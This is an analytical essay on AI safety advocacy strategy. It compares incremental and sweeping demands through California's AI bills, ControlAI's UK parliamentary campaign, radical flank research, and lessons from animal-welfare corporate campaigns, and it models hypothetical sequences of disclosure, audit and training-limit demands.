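Advocates of small demands can fairly say that the large demand failed. SB 1047 would have required audits from 2026, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and California got no frontier safety law that year. SB 53, which he signed in 2025, left out the audits, the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Much of his criticism of SB 1047 also applies to SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold and places its heaviest duties on the largest companies. Since he signed SB 53 anyway, the burden on companies was probably a larger obstacle to SB 1047 than he said.

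Advocates of large demands can reply that SB 1047 made it possible to pass SB 53. The expert group grew out of the fight over the first bill, and Newsom was under pressure after his veto to show he took the risks seriously. A transparency law also looks much more moderate beside a bill that could have blocked releases. If Wiener had opened with SB 53, companies might have fought it as hard as they fought SB 1047, and it could have ended up even weaker.

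We can't tell from this history which is right, because nobody knows what would have happened to a modest bill in 2024. Evidence from other states helps only a little. New York's governor also signed a weaker law than the one the legislature had passed. The stronger version may have given legislators something to trade, or industry may simply have been strong enough to get the bill weakened. Illinois adopted an audit duty after California had enacted a law without one, which supports starting small, but by then SB 1047 had also made audits a familiar idea.

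Events in 2026 complicate both readings. In September, Newsom responded to growing public alarm about AI with an order that revived parts of SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed, including the kill switch (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The state published the resulting recommendations on 18 November (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*; summarised in Newsroom America, 2026, *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards*). In some respects they go further than SB 1047 did.

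| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Recommendations of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the safety standard | The developer, under a general duty of reasonable care | The developer | The state |
| Outside checks | A yearly audit | None required | Independent testing during training, development and deployment |
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut down its model | No requirement | The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency |
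| Limits on development or release | No release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None | The state could cap recursive self-improvement |

The recommendations are not law. Kuang reports that Newsom had raised the possibility of a special legislative session. But Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will probably decide what happens to the recommendations.

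A failed bill can also give officials a text to use later. Those who wanted a kill switch in 2026 could start from a bill that the legislature had debated, amended and passed two years earlier. But only a series of attacks by AI agents renewed the governor's interest in it. An advocate who makes a large demand and loses may be preparing for a crisis that makes the demand popular, but nobody can know whether that crisis will come or leave enough time to act.

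### ControlAI and the British Parliament

ControlAI has tried to win over lawmakers by telling them directly that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Leticia García Martínez, who led its briefings in the United Kingdom, wrote in May 2025 that she had met more than 70 members of Parliament and the devolved legislatures since late 2024. The Guardian reported in *Scores of UK parliamentarians join call to regulate most powerful AI systems* that more than 100 parliamentarians supported the campaign by December 2025.

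The campaign statement warned that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, but it asked the government for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, which the Labour Party had already promised in its 2024 election manifesto. Labour lawmakers could therefore endorse a frank account of the risk without breaking with their party's policy. This is a counterexample to the claim that a modest demand must misstate the danger, since a campaign can describe the whole problem while asking for only part of the solution.

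In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers, roughly 5 percent of the two houses, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a bill to ban superintelligence proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes several such bills in Britain and the United States, including Sobel's. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). A backbencher's bill rarely becomes law in Britain without the government's help, because ministers control most of the parliamentary timetable.

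The smaller demand did not succeed either. The day before Stan's article, The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026) reported that Parliament's joint committee on human rights had called for a comprehensive AI law with a new system of oversight. In October, Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) reported that the government was presenting itself as a world leader on AI regulation while struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

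After about two years of campaigning by ControlAI, many lawmakers are informed and openly worried, but the UK still has no frontier AI law. California had one within 20 months of Wiener's first bill. The comparison is not entirely fair to ControlAI, because Wiener could write and introduce bills himself, and the largest developers are based in his state. It is also hard to tell how much of the support for Sobel's bill came from ControlAI's briefings and how much from the summer's incidents and warnings. Still, signatures are a weak measure of success. They become useful when a government needs votes for a law it is ready to pass, and the British government has not yet been ready to legislate.

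### Pressing both demands at once

A movement can open with both demands if different groups make them. Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. A positive flank effect occurs when the radicals make the moderates look reasonable, so that a government or company grants the moderates' demands. The effect is negative when the radicals discredit everyone associated with the cause.

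Much of the early evidence comes from the American civil rights movement. In *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984), the sociologist Herbert Haines found that moderate organisations received much more money from outside supporters as other parts of the movement became more radical during the 1960s. Donors apparently wanted to strengthen the leaders they preferred. Haines measured income, so his findings do not show that radicals helped moderates win particular laws.

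More recent studies measure public opinion. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, 2020) found that extreme protests, such as blocking roads or damaging property, reduced support for the movements that used them. These findings are compatible, because a protest can make its organisers less popular and still make a moderate group more attractive.

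The most relevant experiments for AI are in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), by Simpson, Willer and Feinberg. They described fictional animal rights and climate groups to 2,772 people and separately varied how radical each group's tactics and aims were. Support for a moderate group rose when another group used radical tactics, but not when the other group had only radical aims.

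This result weakens the case for having some groups make large demands while others make small ones. ControlAI, PauseAI and MIRI ask for drastic measures, but they mostly use briefings, books, petitions and legal marches. If the experiments apply to AI, these groups' demands may do little to make audits or disclosure more popular, and only disruptive tactics, which have drawbacks of their own, would do so. But the experiments tested public opinion, and a governor or chief executive may respond differently. An official who has to bargain with several groups has a practical reason to satisfy the one that asks for the least.

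One response to the bill that Sanders and Casar presented in September 2026 looks like a positive effect. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said they deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously but that a "more measured approach" was necessary. Their proposed ban let him present strong regulation as the middle position. President Trump's reaction looks more like a negative effect. Kuang reports that he dismissed calls for a slowdown as a "conspiracy", although the best-known proposal at that point was Amodei's, which explicitly rejects a pause. Amodei was treated as a radical despite his moderate position. Later that month Trump endorsed the voluntary White House accord. Pressure for mandatory limits may have helped to produce this weak concession, but other explanations are just as plausible.

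Radicals and moderates can also undermine each other. Tyler Johnston's experience with cage-free campaigns suggests that radicals can weaken a real reform by calling it a scam. Moderates can do similar damage by assuring legislators that a disclosure law has dealt with the problem. The two groups work best together if moderates describe their demand as a first step and radicals criticise its limits without denying its effects.

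Organisations often make both small and large demands. PauseAI asks for a halt, but it also organised the British letter that accused Google of publishing its safety information late. Malo Bourgon of MIRI signed the letter asking the US Senate for standards and audits.

### Should safety-minded employees leave?

Advocates also disagree about where people who want safer AI can exert the most pressure. Yoshua Bengio's *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) addresses this question to researchers he trained and others who built on his work in deep learning. He acknowledges that employees have far more information and resources than the public, and says he is not judging those who stay. But he thinks safety work at the companies is not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also does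 not expect governments to regulate AI sufficiently in time.

If Bengio is right, safety staff who stay may help a company more than they restrain it, because they make its products more reliable and their presence reassures customers and officials. He wants them to join organisations outside the AI race, including LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. He reports that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. LawZero would gain from the departures he recommends, and he gave up nothing commercially by making the argument.

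Jacob Coxon's case supports both sides. He resigned from Anthropic on 9 September 2026 with a public warning about human extinction. In *AISN #81*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe a surge in public attention over the following days, which grew when company leaders called for a slowdown. Kuang also mentions the resignation among the events that preceded the order Newsom signed nine days later.

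Other researchers had left with such warnings before Coxon. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that the difference this time was that important staff who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. This made the warning more credible, because the company could not dismiss it as the view of one unhappy former employee. If those staff had all left years earlier, journalists would have had nobody inside the company to ask.

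Employees who resign also give up the threat of resigning, and with it most of their influence over decisions, except what they have by speaking publicly. A large group could get more from a joint ultimatum, such as a promise to leave unless the company gives outside evaluators permanent access by a certain date. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* did not make such a threat.

Benton took a third route by leaving Anthropic's safety team and announcing that he would join METR. He agrees with Coxon that the companies are imposing an unprecedented level of risk, but his new job depends on those companies continuing to let evaluators in. Since auditors with the right skills are scarce, people like him may add more to outside verification than they could to a company's large safety staff. This route is much more useful to advocates whose next demand is for audits than to those who want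 development to stop.

### Those who reject the destination

Some critics object to the ladder itself. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but think how quickly people and organisations change will limit its effects more than the models' abilities will. AI may find new drugs quickly, for instance, but clinical trials still take years. They believe many AI company leaders ignore such bottlenecks, and that some of the industry's strongest critics make the same mistake when they treat slowing AI progress as the main way to keep people safe.

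They would therefore concentrate on reforming institutions and on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think a plan that relies on a few developers behaving well will not be enough. A campaigner who accepted this would spend less effort on training limits and more on measures such as better security for hospitals and power grids, which would help no matter which company's model was involved in an attack. The view builds on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, in which Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet and reject treating it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species.

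This position overlaps with the argument for starting small. Rishi Bommasani was also a lead author of California's report on frontier AI, and all three want more evidence about how fast AI is improving. They can support disclosure and evaluation for their own sake, without wanting the later demands. They also accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, and object mainly when preserving the status quo becomes the goal.

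Their disagreement with the advocates of pacing depends partly on whether AI can automate AI research. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended work, and in their own tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers by leading AI agents. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled challenges their view, since the company's own organisation did not prevent the acceleration. But that estimate applied only to well-specified tasks, where they would expect AI to do best. Even if they are wrong about research, they could still be right that hospitals, courts and governments will change slowly. That would make fast-improving AI more dangerous in some ways, because institutions would have less time to prepare for each new model.

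David Sacks thinks AI companies' safety proposals serve the companies themselves. In October 2025, when he was the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, he accused Anthropic on X of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes the rules to protect itself, in this case from start-ups that cannot afford to comply. On this view, early demands deserve the most suspicion, because a company would first volunteer for rules that it can easily meet and its smaller rivals cannot.

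Amodei answered within days that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempts smaller companies. That is true of its heaviest duties, so Sacks's charge is weak against SB 53, but it is stronger against some of the larger demands. If every advanced system needed federal approval, as under the Sanders and Casar bill, an established developer with hundreds of lawyers would have an advantage over a new one. Advocates can reduce this problem by setting thresholds high and keeping companies out of the body that writes the rules. Sacks would probably still object, since he wanted less regulation in general and his criticism of Anthropic also served that aim.

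### What divides the sides

The advocates disagree first about how much time is left. Passing laws one step at a time can be slow. In California, Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and the state has until May 2027 to publish the criteria for organisations that will verify developers' safety. Anyone who expects uncontrollable AI within two years, as Benton fears is possible, has time for perhaps one more step of that length. Someone who expects institutions to slow AI's effects for decades has time to learn from each law before proposing the next.

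Short timelines do not automatically favour the large demand, because they make a ban harder to achieve as well as more urgent. An international prohibition needs agreement between rival states and a way to verify compliance. This difficulty is partly why Amodei and Bengio both call for slowing down but recommend such different actions. Amodei looks for measures that companies can begin now, while Bengio doubts that the companies will do enough, whatever they promise.

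They also disagree about how the public responds to a concession. A small victory could weaken the pressure behind the next demand if people relax once a company publishes a framework or signs an accord, or strengthen it if people come to think that change is possible. The events of late 2026 give limited support to the second possibility, at least for organised groups. A little more than a week after six companies signed the White House accord, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reported that the group Guardrails Action was threatening politicians with "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulation. But committed campaigners are the people least likely to be satisfied by a voluntary accord. The wider surge of attention in September followed a resignation and warnings from company leaders, so it is weak evidence of how ordinary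 voters react to concessions.

The third source of disagreement is trust in the companies. Someone who believes Anthropic's account of its motives can treat its framework as an honest first attempt and its request for regulation as help. Casar, Bengio and Sacks consider companies' promises a poor basis for policy, though Sacks disagrees with the other two about whether government should intervene. Someone who distrusts a company can still make a modest demand, provided the wording leaves the company little room for relabeling.

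## How do three complete sequences compare?

Advocates have to choose a whole sequence of demands, because the value of an early demand depends partly on what it leads to. The three ladders below were constructed for comparison, and no group has proposed them in exactly this form. The first starts with public information, the second with outside access to a company, and the third with a promise to stop. Each has three rungs and ends in a restriction that a developer cannot lift alone.

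### Disclosure first

Advocates first ask for a safety framework with measurable thresholds and a log of every change. An outsider then reports on whether the company follows the framework, and finally legislators put thresholds into law.

| | Measurable framework | Outside report | Thresholds in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | The company publishes a testable threshold and a safeguard for each major danger, with a dated log of changes | An outsider reports every year on whether the company followed its framework | Legislators set minimum thresholds and safeguards for all large developers |
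| Proof of compliance | Two outsiders with the same test results agree on whether a model crossed a threshold | The report covers every threshold and lists the evidence the company withheld | A regulator receives the test results and can take a developer to court |
| What the next rung needs from it | A stable text to compare with the company's conduct | Evidence about which thresholds work in practice | No rung follows, but regulators need the power to update the thresholds |
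| Signal to move up | Two developers publish thresholds that outsiders can compare | The reports cover a major release at two developers, or expose a breach | Advocates turn to enforcement and to other countries |
| Fallback if refused | Ask for a threshold for cyberattacks alone, where the incidents of 2026 make a refusal hard to defend | Ask large customers to require the report in their contracts | Ask for a law that makes companies give a year's notice before weakening a threshold |

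OpenAI's framework failed the two-outsiders test in February 2026, when the company and its critics disagreed about whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed extra safeguards. California already requires large developers to publish frameworks and explain material changes, so the first demand on this ladder is mostly for better content in those frameworks.

There is some evidence that small disclosures make a company easier to influence later. McDonnell, King and Soule (2015), in *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*, followed 300 large American firms from 1993 to 2009. They took 121 cases in which a firm began to publish a social responsibility report or set up a board committee on social responsibility, and matched each with a similar firm that had not. The adopters became more receptive than the matched firms to shareholder proposals on social issues, and the difference was still there four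 years later. Few adopters were granting a request, and only three firms published their first report in the year after shareholders had asked for one. McDonnell and colleagues think that firms adopted these measures to defend their image, but that the measures gave critics more information and added people inside the firm who could hold it to account.

This only modestly supports starting with disclosure. In the combined sample, the matched firms became less receptive over the same period, which accounts for part of the difference. A firm could also count as receptive just by letting shareholders vote on a proposal, which is a much smaller concession than delaying a model.

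### Verification first

On the second ladder, an auditor checks claims the company has already made. Evaluators then work inside the company and publish what they find, and eventually an adverse finding can stop a model.

| | Audit of existing claims | Embedded evaluators free to publish | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | An auditor checks the safety claims the company has already published | Several evaluators work inside the company all year and publish without its approval | An adverse finding stops a release or the next training run until the company fixes the problem |
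| Proof of compliance | The auditor publishes a verdict on each claim, including those it could not check | Detailed reports appear every three months, with the terms of access and a list of refusals | The company has held a model back, or has rehearsed doing so in front of the evaluators |
| What the next rung needs from it | A list of important claims that nobody can check without deeper access | A record of findings reliable enough to justify a delay | No rung follows, but the company needs a way to appeal |
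| Signal to move up | The auditor cannot settle an important claim from documents and tests | The company goes ahead despite a serious published finding | Advocates ask other developers to accept the same power |
| Fallback if refused | Ask for an audit of one claim after an incident | Ask for a three-month placement on one subject, such as how the company monitors its AI agents | Ask the board to answer an adverse finding in public before the release |

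Evaluators have already written much of the detail. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's own safety claims. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least quarterly. These would start with the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the agents' permissions and security controls, and the models' alignment.

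To judge whether evaluators are free to publish, advocates can use AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The letter calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose their conflicts of interest. It also calls for evaluating organisations to have no other significant business with frontier developers and to accept no payment that depends on their findings. Anthropic's arrangements might not meet these conditions, because the company removed material from METR's November assessment and Accenture would have to show that it does no other significant business with Anthropic.

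The power to block a model is a much larger step than the two before it. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a developer's decisions, and GovAI wants clear procedures for escalating a concern. But if evaluators had a veto, staff might speak less openly to them, and evaluators might hesitate to report a problem if the report would cost the company billions of dollars. Advocates could reduce both effects by having evaluators report the facts and a public authority decide, within a fixed number of days, whether to block the model.

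A company that wanted to resist a block would probably attack the evaluators' neutrality or their methods. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have already faced attacks over their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety work. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) notes that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Evaluators can publish an uncertain finding with its caveats, but an authority needs stronger evidence to stop a product.

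### Limits first

The third ladder opens with a conditional commitment to stop training.

| | Conditional commitment | Trial of mutual verification | Limit on every developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | The company promises to stop training at a stated threshold if named competitors make the same promise | Two companies let a neutral team check a rule at both of them for three months | A law or an international agreement sets the limit for all frontier developers |
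| Proof of compliance | A signed text names the threshold, the competitors and the outsider who decides when a model reaches it | The team finds nearly all the violations that the companies planted as a test | Inspectors can enter any large developer, and no developer can opt out |
| What the next rung needs from it | Thresholds similar enough for one team to check | A measured detection rate, and a list of the records inspectors need | No rung follows, but governments need a way to revise the limit |
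| Signal to move up | Two leading developers sign compatible promises | The team catches cheating often enough that neither company would gain by it | Advocates turn to countries outside the agreement |
| Fallback if refused | Ask the company to say which competitors' promises would be enough | Let the team practise on records of old training runs | Ask for a legal waiting period before a developer uses a new model to build the next |

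In the trial, one senior person at each company could secretly order small, undeclared training runs for the neutral team to find. Suppose winning the race is so valuable that a company will cheat unless the chance of detection is above 78 percent. If the team found 8 out of 10, ten runs would be too few to show that detection is likely enough, because the 95 percent confidence interval goes from 44 to 97 percent. If it found 45 out of 50, the interval would start at about 78 percent, and the companies could trust the result.

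The companies could reduce their antitrust risk by having the team check whether each company follows rules it adopted alone, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait. They would then be agreeing on a method of inspection, not on the pace of development.

This ladder is the hardest to start, because two competitors have to accept a serious limit before anyone has tested the inspections. A refusal would still be informative, because a developer that blames its competitors for its speed has little reason to reject a promise that binds it only if they make the same promise.

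Advocates can also combine parts of the ladders. Experienced embedded evaluators could staff the neutral team, and an authority that can block a model could use the thresholds from a measurable framework.

### What is a ladder worth?

A simple model compares a ladder with a direct demand for everything at once. For each rung, advocates estimate the chance of winning it if they have won all the earlier ones (*p*), and the value it adds (*v*). The value of a three-rung ladder is

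*V* = *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₁*p*₂*v*₂ + *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃*v*₃

They leave out any rung that would come too late to matter. The figures in this example are invented.

| Rung | Chance of winning it after the earlier ones | Chance of getting this far | Value it adds | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.08 | 20 | 1.6 |
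| Whole ladder | | | 25 | 4.0 |

A direct demand that delivered all three at once would be worth 25 points. The ladder has an expected value of 4.0 points, so the direct demand does better only if its chance of success is above 16 percent (4.0 ÷ 25). Advocates who use the ladder reach the top only 8 percent of the time, but the smaller wins on the way contribute 2.4 of the 4.0 points.

If there is time for only two rungs, the ladder is worth 2.4, and the direct demand needs a 9.6 percent chance of success to match it. Relabeling can reduce the ladder's value by as much. If a company meets the first demand in name only, and this cuts the chance of winning the second from 50 to 25 percent, each of the three rungs contributes 0.8, and the total is again 2.4. With both problems, the ladder is worth 1.6 and the break-even chance falls to 6.4 percent.

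Nobody has measured any of these probabilities or values, so a campaign cannot use the model to choose a ladder. The model is more useful for finding out why advocates disagree. For example, if two advocates both give a ban a 12 percent chance, the one who expects time for three rungs should prefer the ladder, and the one who expects time for only two should prefer the ban.

The disclosure ladder is the most like the example, because it starts easily and its last step is very hard. It is also very vulnerable to both problems, since companies write the first text themselves and legislation is slow. The first demand on the verification ladder is now almost certain to be met, at least in name, because six companies have promised to hire auditors. Its value depends mostly on whether those audits leave anything evaluators can use.

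The difficulty with the limits ladder is winning the first rung. If the chance of winning it is 20 percent instead of 80, with nothing else changed, the ladder is worth 1.0. To bring it back to 4.0, advocates would need to be certain of winning the second rung and have a 75 percent chance of winning the third. Supporters could fairly reply that a signed promise to stop is worth more than 1 even if nothing follows.

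The model leaves out several things:

- A failed large demand can make later demands easier or harder to win.
- A company that foresees the later demands may resist the first one more strongly.
- A company can withdraw a concession, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.
- A limit loses value with every month of delay if developers are building more dangerous models in the meantime.
- Campaigns cost money and staff time, and some rungs cost far more than others.

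The best sequence can depend on how much a failed large demand harms later ones. Suppose advocates open with a direct demand that has a 5 percent chance of success, and start the ladder only if they lose. If losing does no harm, the plan is worth 0.05 × 25 + 0.95 × 4.0, or about 5.1, compared with 4.0 for the ladder alone. If the attempt uses up the time for one rung, the plan is worth only about 3.5. It is unclear from the history of SB 1047 which case is more realistic.

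A more serious problem for anyone who publishes a ladder is that the company can foresee the later demands. *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron and Diermeier, 2007) models a campaign as a demand, a reward for accepting it and a harm for refusing. If activists cannot commit to stopping after a win, the company fights from the beginning, because a concession only invites a larger demand. If they can commit to stopping, a company that is open to bargaining concedes immediately.

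Advocates could therefore promise that if a developer admits evaluators on the agreed terms, they will make no new demand of it for six months and will take their next demand to a competitor or a legislature. Baron and Diermeier find that activists who campaign repeatedly have a reason to keep such promises, since their reputation affects how later targets respond. But no single group can make this promise on behalf of PauseAI, state legislators and a company's staff.

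### One demand or a bundle?

Animal advocates have campaigned on a large scale for both single demands, such as cage-free eggs, and composite ones, such as the Better Chicken Commitment for chickens raised for meat. According to Animal Ask's *Corporate Campaigns*, each added element can help the animals more, but it also costs the company more and makes the demand harder to explain to the public and executives. In principle, campaigners should add the most cost-effective elements first and stop when the total cost to companies reaches the damage a campaign could do. Cage-free eggs were within that limit. Switching American production would cost about $6 billion, while a rough estimate of the damage from successful campaigns against food retailers is $7.5 billion to $37.5 billion.

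The Better Chicken Commitment has five parts: more space, better housing, more humane slaughter, slower-growing breeds and outside verification. *Tactics In Practice*, a review by Faunalytics, a research group that serves animal advocates, reports that by February 2026 companies had fulfilled 64 percent of the cage-free pledges due by the end of 2025, but only 6 percent of the Better Chicken pledges due by the same date. Of the companies with Better Chicken pledges due, 76 percent had not publicly reported any progress.

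Bundling explains only part of this gap. Cage-free campaigns began earlier, and ten American states have restricted caged eggs by law. Production costs rise by similar amounts, 8 to 19 percent or more for cage-free eggs and 6 to 22 percent for Better Chicken meat, but a chicken restaurant spends far more on meat than on eggs.

Companies resisted changing chicken breeds much more than the rest of the bundle. Retail Insight Network reports that 36 companies had made less than 10 percent progress on this change, and another 17 had made none. KFC said it would give chickens more space but keep conventional breeds, according to Poultry News. In February 2026, eight businesses that control or franchise 18 chains left the commitment for an industry framework that allows fast-growing breeds (Ellichipuram, 2026, *KFC, Nando’s and other chains withdraw from UK chicken welfare pledge*).

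One hard part can make a company unlikely to complete a whole bundle of demands. If the company has a 90 percent chance of completing each of four easy parts and a 10 percent chance of completing the hard one, its chance of completing all five is less than 7 percent.

Full compliance is a strict standard, though. Campaigners estimate that about 80 percent of British chicken production now gives birds more space, while slower-growing breeds have risen only from 4 or 5 percent in 2017 to around 10 percent. The bundle may have helped win the easier demands. A single demand for space might have achieved as much, or companies might have bargained that down too.

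The demand for embedded evaluators combines access, editorial control and a choice of several organisations. A developer can grant the access but keep control of publication, much as KFC offered its chickens more space but kept the same breeds. Advocates should decide in advance which part they cannot give up, in this case the freedom to publish, and say publicly that granting the other parts without it does not count as compliance.

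Some demands belong together. According to Retail Insight Network, more space and better light may do little for a bird whose rapid growth makes it ill. The Senate letter combines audits with government standards for a similar reason. But when each part is useful on its own, the chicken campaigns support asking for one at a time.

Animal Ask also considers a campaign futile if the company has no practical alternative to its current conduct. Ten years ago, for example, egg producers had no proven way to avoid killing male chicks. A demand for the highest assurance levels would have the same flaw today, since auditors cannot yet provide them. Brundage and colleagues want leading companies to run early pilots of the methods, and advocates could ask for those pilots instead.

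### The leader or the laggard?

Large food companies gave animal advocates unusual leverage. Coefficient Giving's *A Case Study on Corporate Campaigns for Farm Animal Welfare* (2025) notes that McDonald's alone buys billions of eggs a year, so one pledge can change practices on many farms. Frontier AI is even more concentrated, but a developer's pledge binds only that developer. The closest equivalent to McDonald's is a large customer, such as a government or a bank, that buys from several developers and can set the same condition for all of them.

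When a company refuses a demand, campaigners sometimes put pressure on its business partners instead. Experienced campaigners told Faunalytics that this is one of the most dependable ways to overcome resistance. It could work on a developer with few consumer products, provided its customers could switch to another model.

Among developers, the best target depends on how they compete. *Target Selection by Activists and the Structure of Competition* models two firms in the same industry. If their products are distinct, the activist tends to choose the firm already inclined to regulate itself, such as the market leader. If their products are nearly interchangeable, the activist chooses the less willing firm.

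AI developers can distinguish themselves through openness about safety, so it makes sense to ask the most willing company to admit evaluators first. But they compete much more directly on capability, and if only the willing company slows down, its customers can move to the others. A demand that would slow development should therefore go to the less willing companies too, preferably on the same day.

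Willing companies have some reason to feel badly treated. *Good Firms, Good Targets* (King and McDonnell, 2015) found from boycott data that firms with a responsible image were more likely to become targets, partly because their lapses were more noticeable. Activists in Baron and Diermeier's model also ask more of a company whose practices are already better. Both results support Tyler Johnston's worry that pressure falls hardest on the most candid companies.

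Faunalytics warns that early wins often come from the most willing companies and that the last holdouts may cost far more to influence. Advocates may spend their whole budget on the leader and have nothing left for the companies that most need pressure.

The choice therefore differs between the ladders:

- For a measurable framework, start with the developer whose thresholds are vaguest, because its competitors' documents provide a model.
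- For embedded evaluators, start with Anthropic, which has already admitted METR, and ask it to give up its control over what METR can publish. Then take the improved terms to the others.
- For a conditional commitment, approach the two most advanced developers together. A promise from a company far behind them would not slow the race.

### When to move up, fall back or skip a rung

Advocates should move up the ladder once a demand has produced what the next one needs, even if some companies have not complied. Full compliance could take years. Leading American restaurants and convenience stores took an average of 6.57 years to fulfil their cage-free pledges, according to Faunalytics. If one auditor reports being unable to check an important claim, that is enough to justify asking for deeper access, even if some other developers have not hired an auditor.

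A breach can also be a reason to move up the ladder. If a company ignores its own framework, asking for a better one will probably achieve little, but asking for an outside report becomes easier to defend.

When a company refuses, campaigners can give way on the deadline, the number of models covered or the substance. Animal groups have usually preferred to give way on the deadline. In an open letter quoted in Public Sector Catering, they offered more time to the chains that left the Better Chicken Commitment but asked them to restore the whole pledge, "including the breed component". After a campaign, the grocery chain Ahold Delhaize promised to meet its missed 2025 cage-free goal by 2032.

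A seven-year extension would be useless in AI, where a model can become obsolete in months. An extension should last weeks, and the company should deliver something in the meantime, such as a signed contract with the evaluator. If those terms can't be met, the demand should cover fewer models instead. Outsiders learn more from a full investigation of one model than from a superficial review of ten, and once the company has allowed one full investigation, it will find it harder to call the next one impossible.

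Some fallbacks do not need the developer's consent. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, with the strictest ones for uses such as health and defence. They also want governments to require explicit insurance for AI risks when buying from frontier developers. An insurer that has to pay for accidents has its own reason to ask for an audit.

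Skipping a rung makes sense when events have already achieved what that rung was meant to achieve, or have made a larger demand winnable. In the worked example, advocates who go straight to the second rung give up the first rung's value. If they win the second, they get 4 points and a 20 percent chance of 20 more, so skipping is worth 8 points times their chance of winning the second rung directly. The full ladder is worth 4.0 points, so skipping is better if that chance is above 50 percent. If there is time for only two rungs, starting at the bottom is worth 2.4 points, and a chance above 30 percent is enough.

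The first rung of the verification ladder is the obvious candidate, because the signatories of the White House accord are already due to hire auditors. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California and dozens of other governments also want to make AI audits mandatory, although lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

Advocates should check that the audits produce evidence they can use to support the next demand, for embedded evaluators. If a company signs an audit contract but keeps its scope secret, outsiders will not learn which claims the auditor could not settle, and will have little evidence that deeper access is necessary. Advocates should then ask the company to publish the scope and results first. If the company publishes them, advocates can go straight to demanding embedded evaluators.
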